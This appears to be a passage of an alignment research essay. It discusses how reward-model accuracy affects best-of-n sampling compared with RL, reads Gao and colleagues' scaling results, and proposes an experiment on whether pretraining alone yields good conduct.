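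Real scorers make best-of-n results harder to interpret, because failures at large n may come from the scorer rather than the reference model. Huang and colleagues showed that the quality of best-of-n depends on both the scorer's accuracy and the reference model's coverage. Better scorers remove the first source of failure but not the second, so best-of-n should become a better way to study the reference model as reward models improve.

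Comparing best-of-n with RL may become less useful for learning about the pretrained model. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a scorer that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but in RL it can do worse than a less accurate scorer. Better scorers could therefore widen the gap between the two methods even if the model that generates the samples stays the same.

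Evidence about more capable models is thin. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the larger reference model started with a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Hubinger and colleagues read this as a sign that scale works mainly by improving the prior, as their conditioning hypothesis predicts, but they concede that rival hypotheses may well predict the same result. The result fits two rows of the table equally well. It doesn't rule out the row about fine-tuning either, because both reference models had been through supervised fine-tuning.

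A more telling experiment would use pretrained models of several sizes whose training data contains no assistant conversations. If pretraining on ordinary human text produces good conduct, larger models should need fewer samples to give an acceptable response and more to give an unacceptable one. If pretraining mainly widens the range of behavior a model can produce, neither kind of response should become harder to find as the models grow. If good conduct comes from assistant data, the larger models should know more but still need a great many samples to produce one that refuses to help with a crime.
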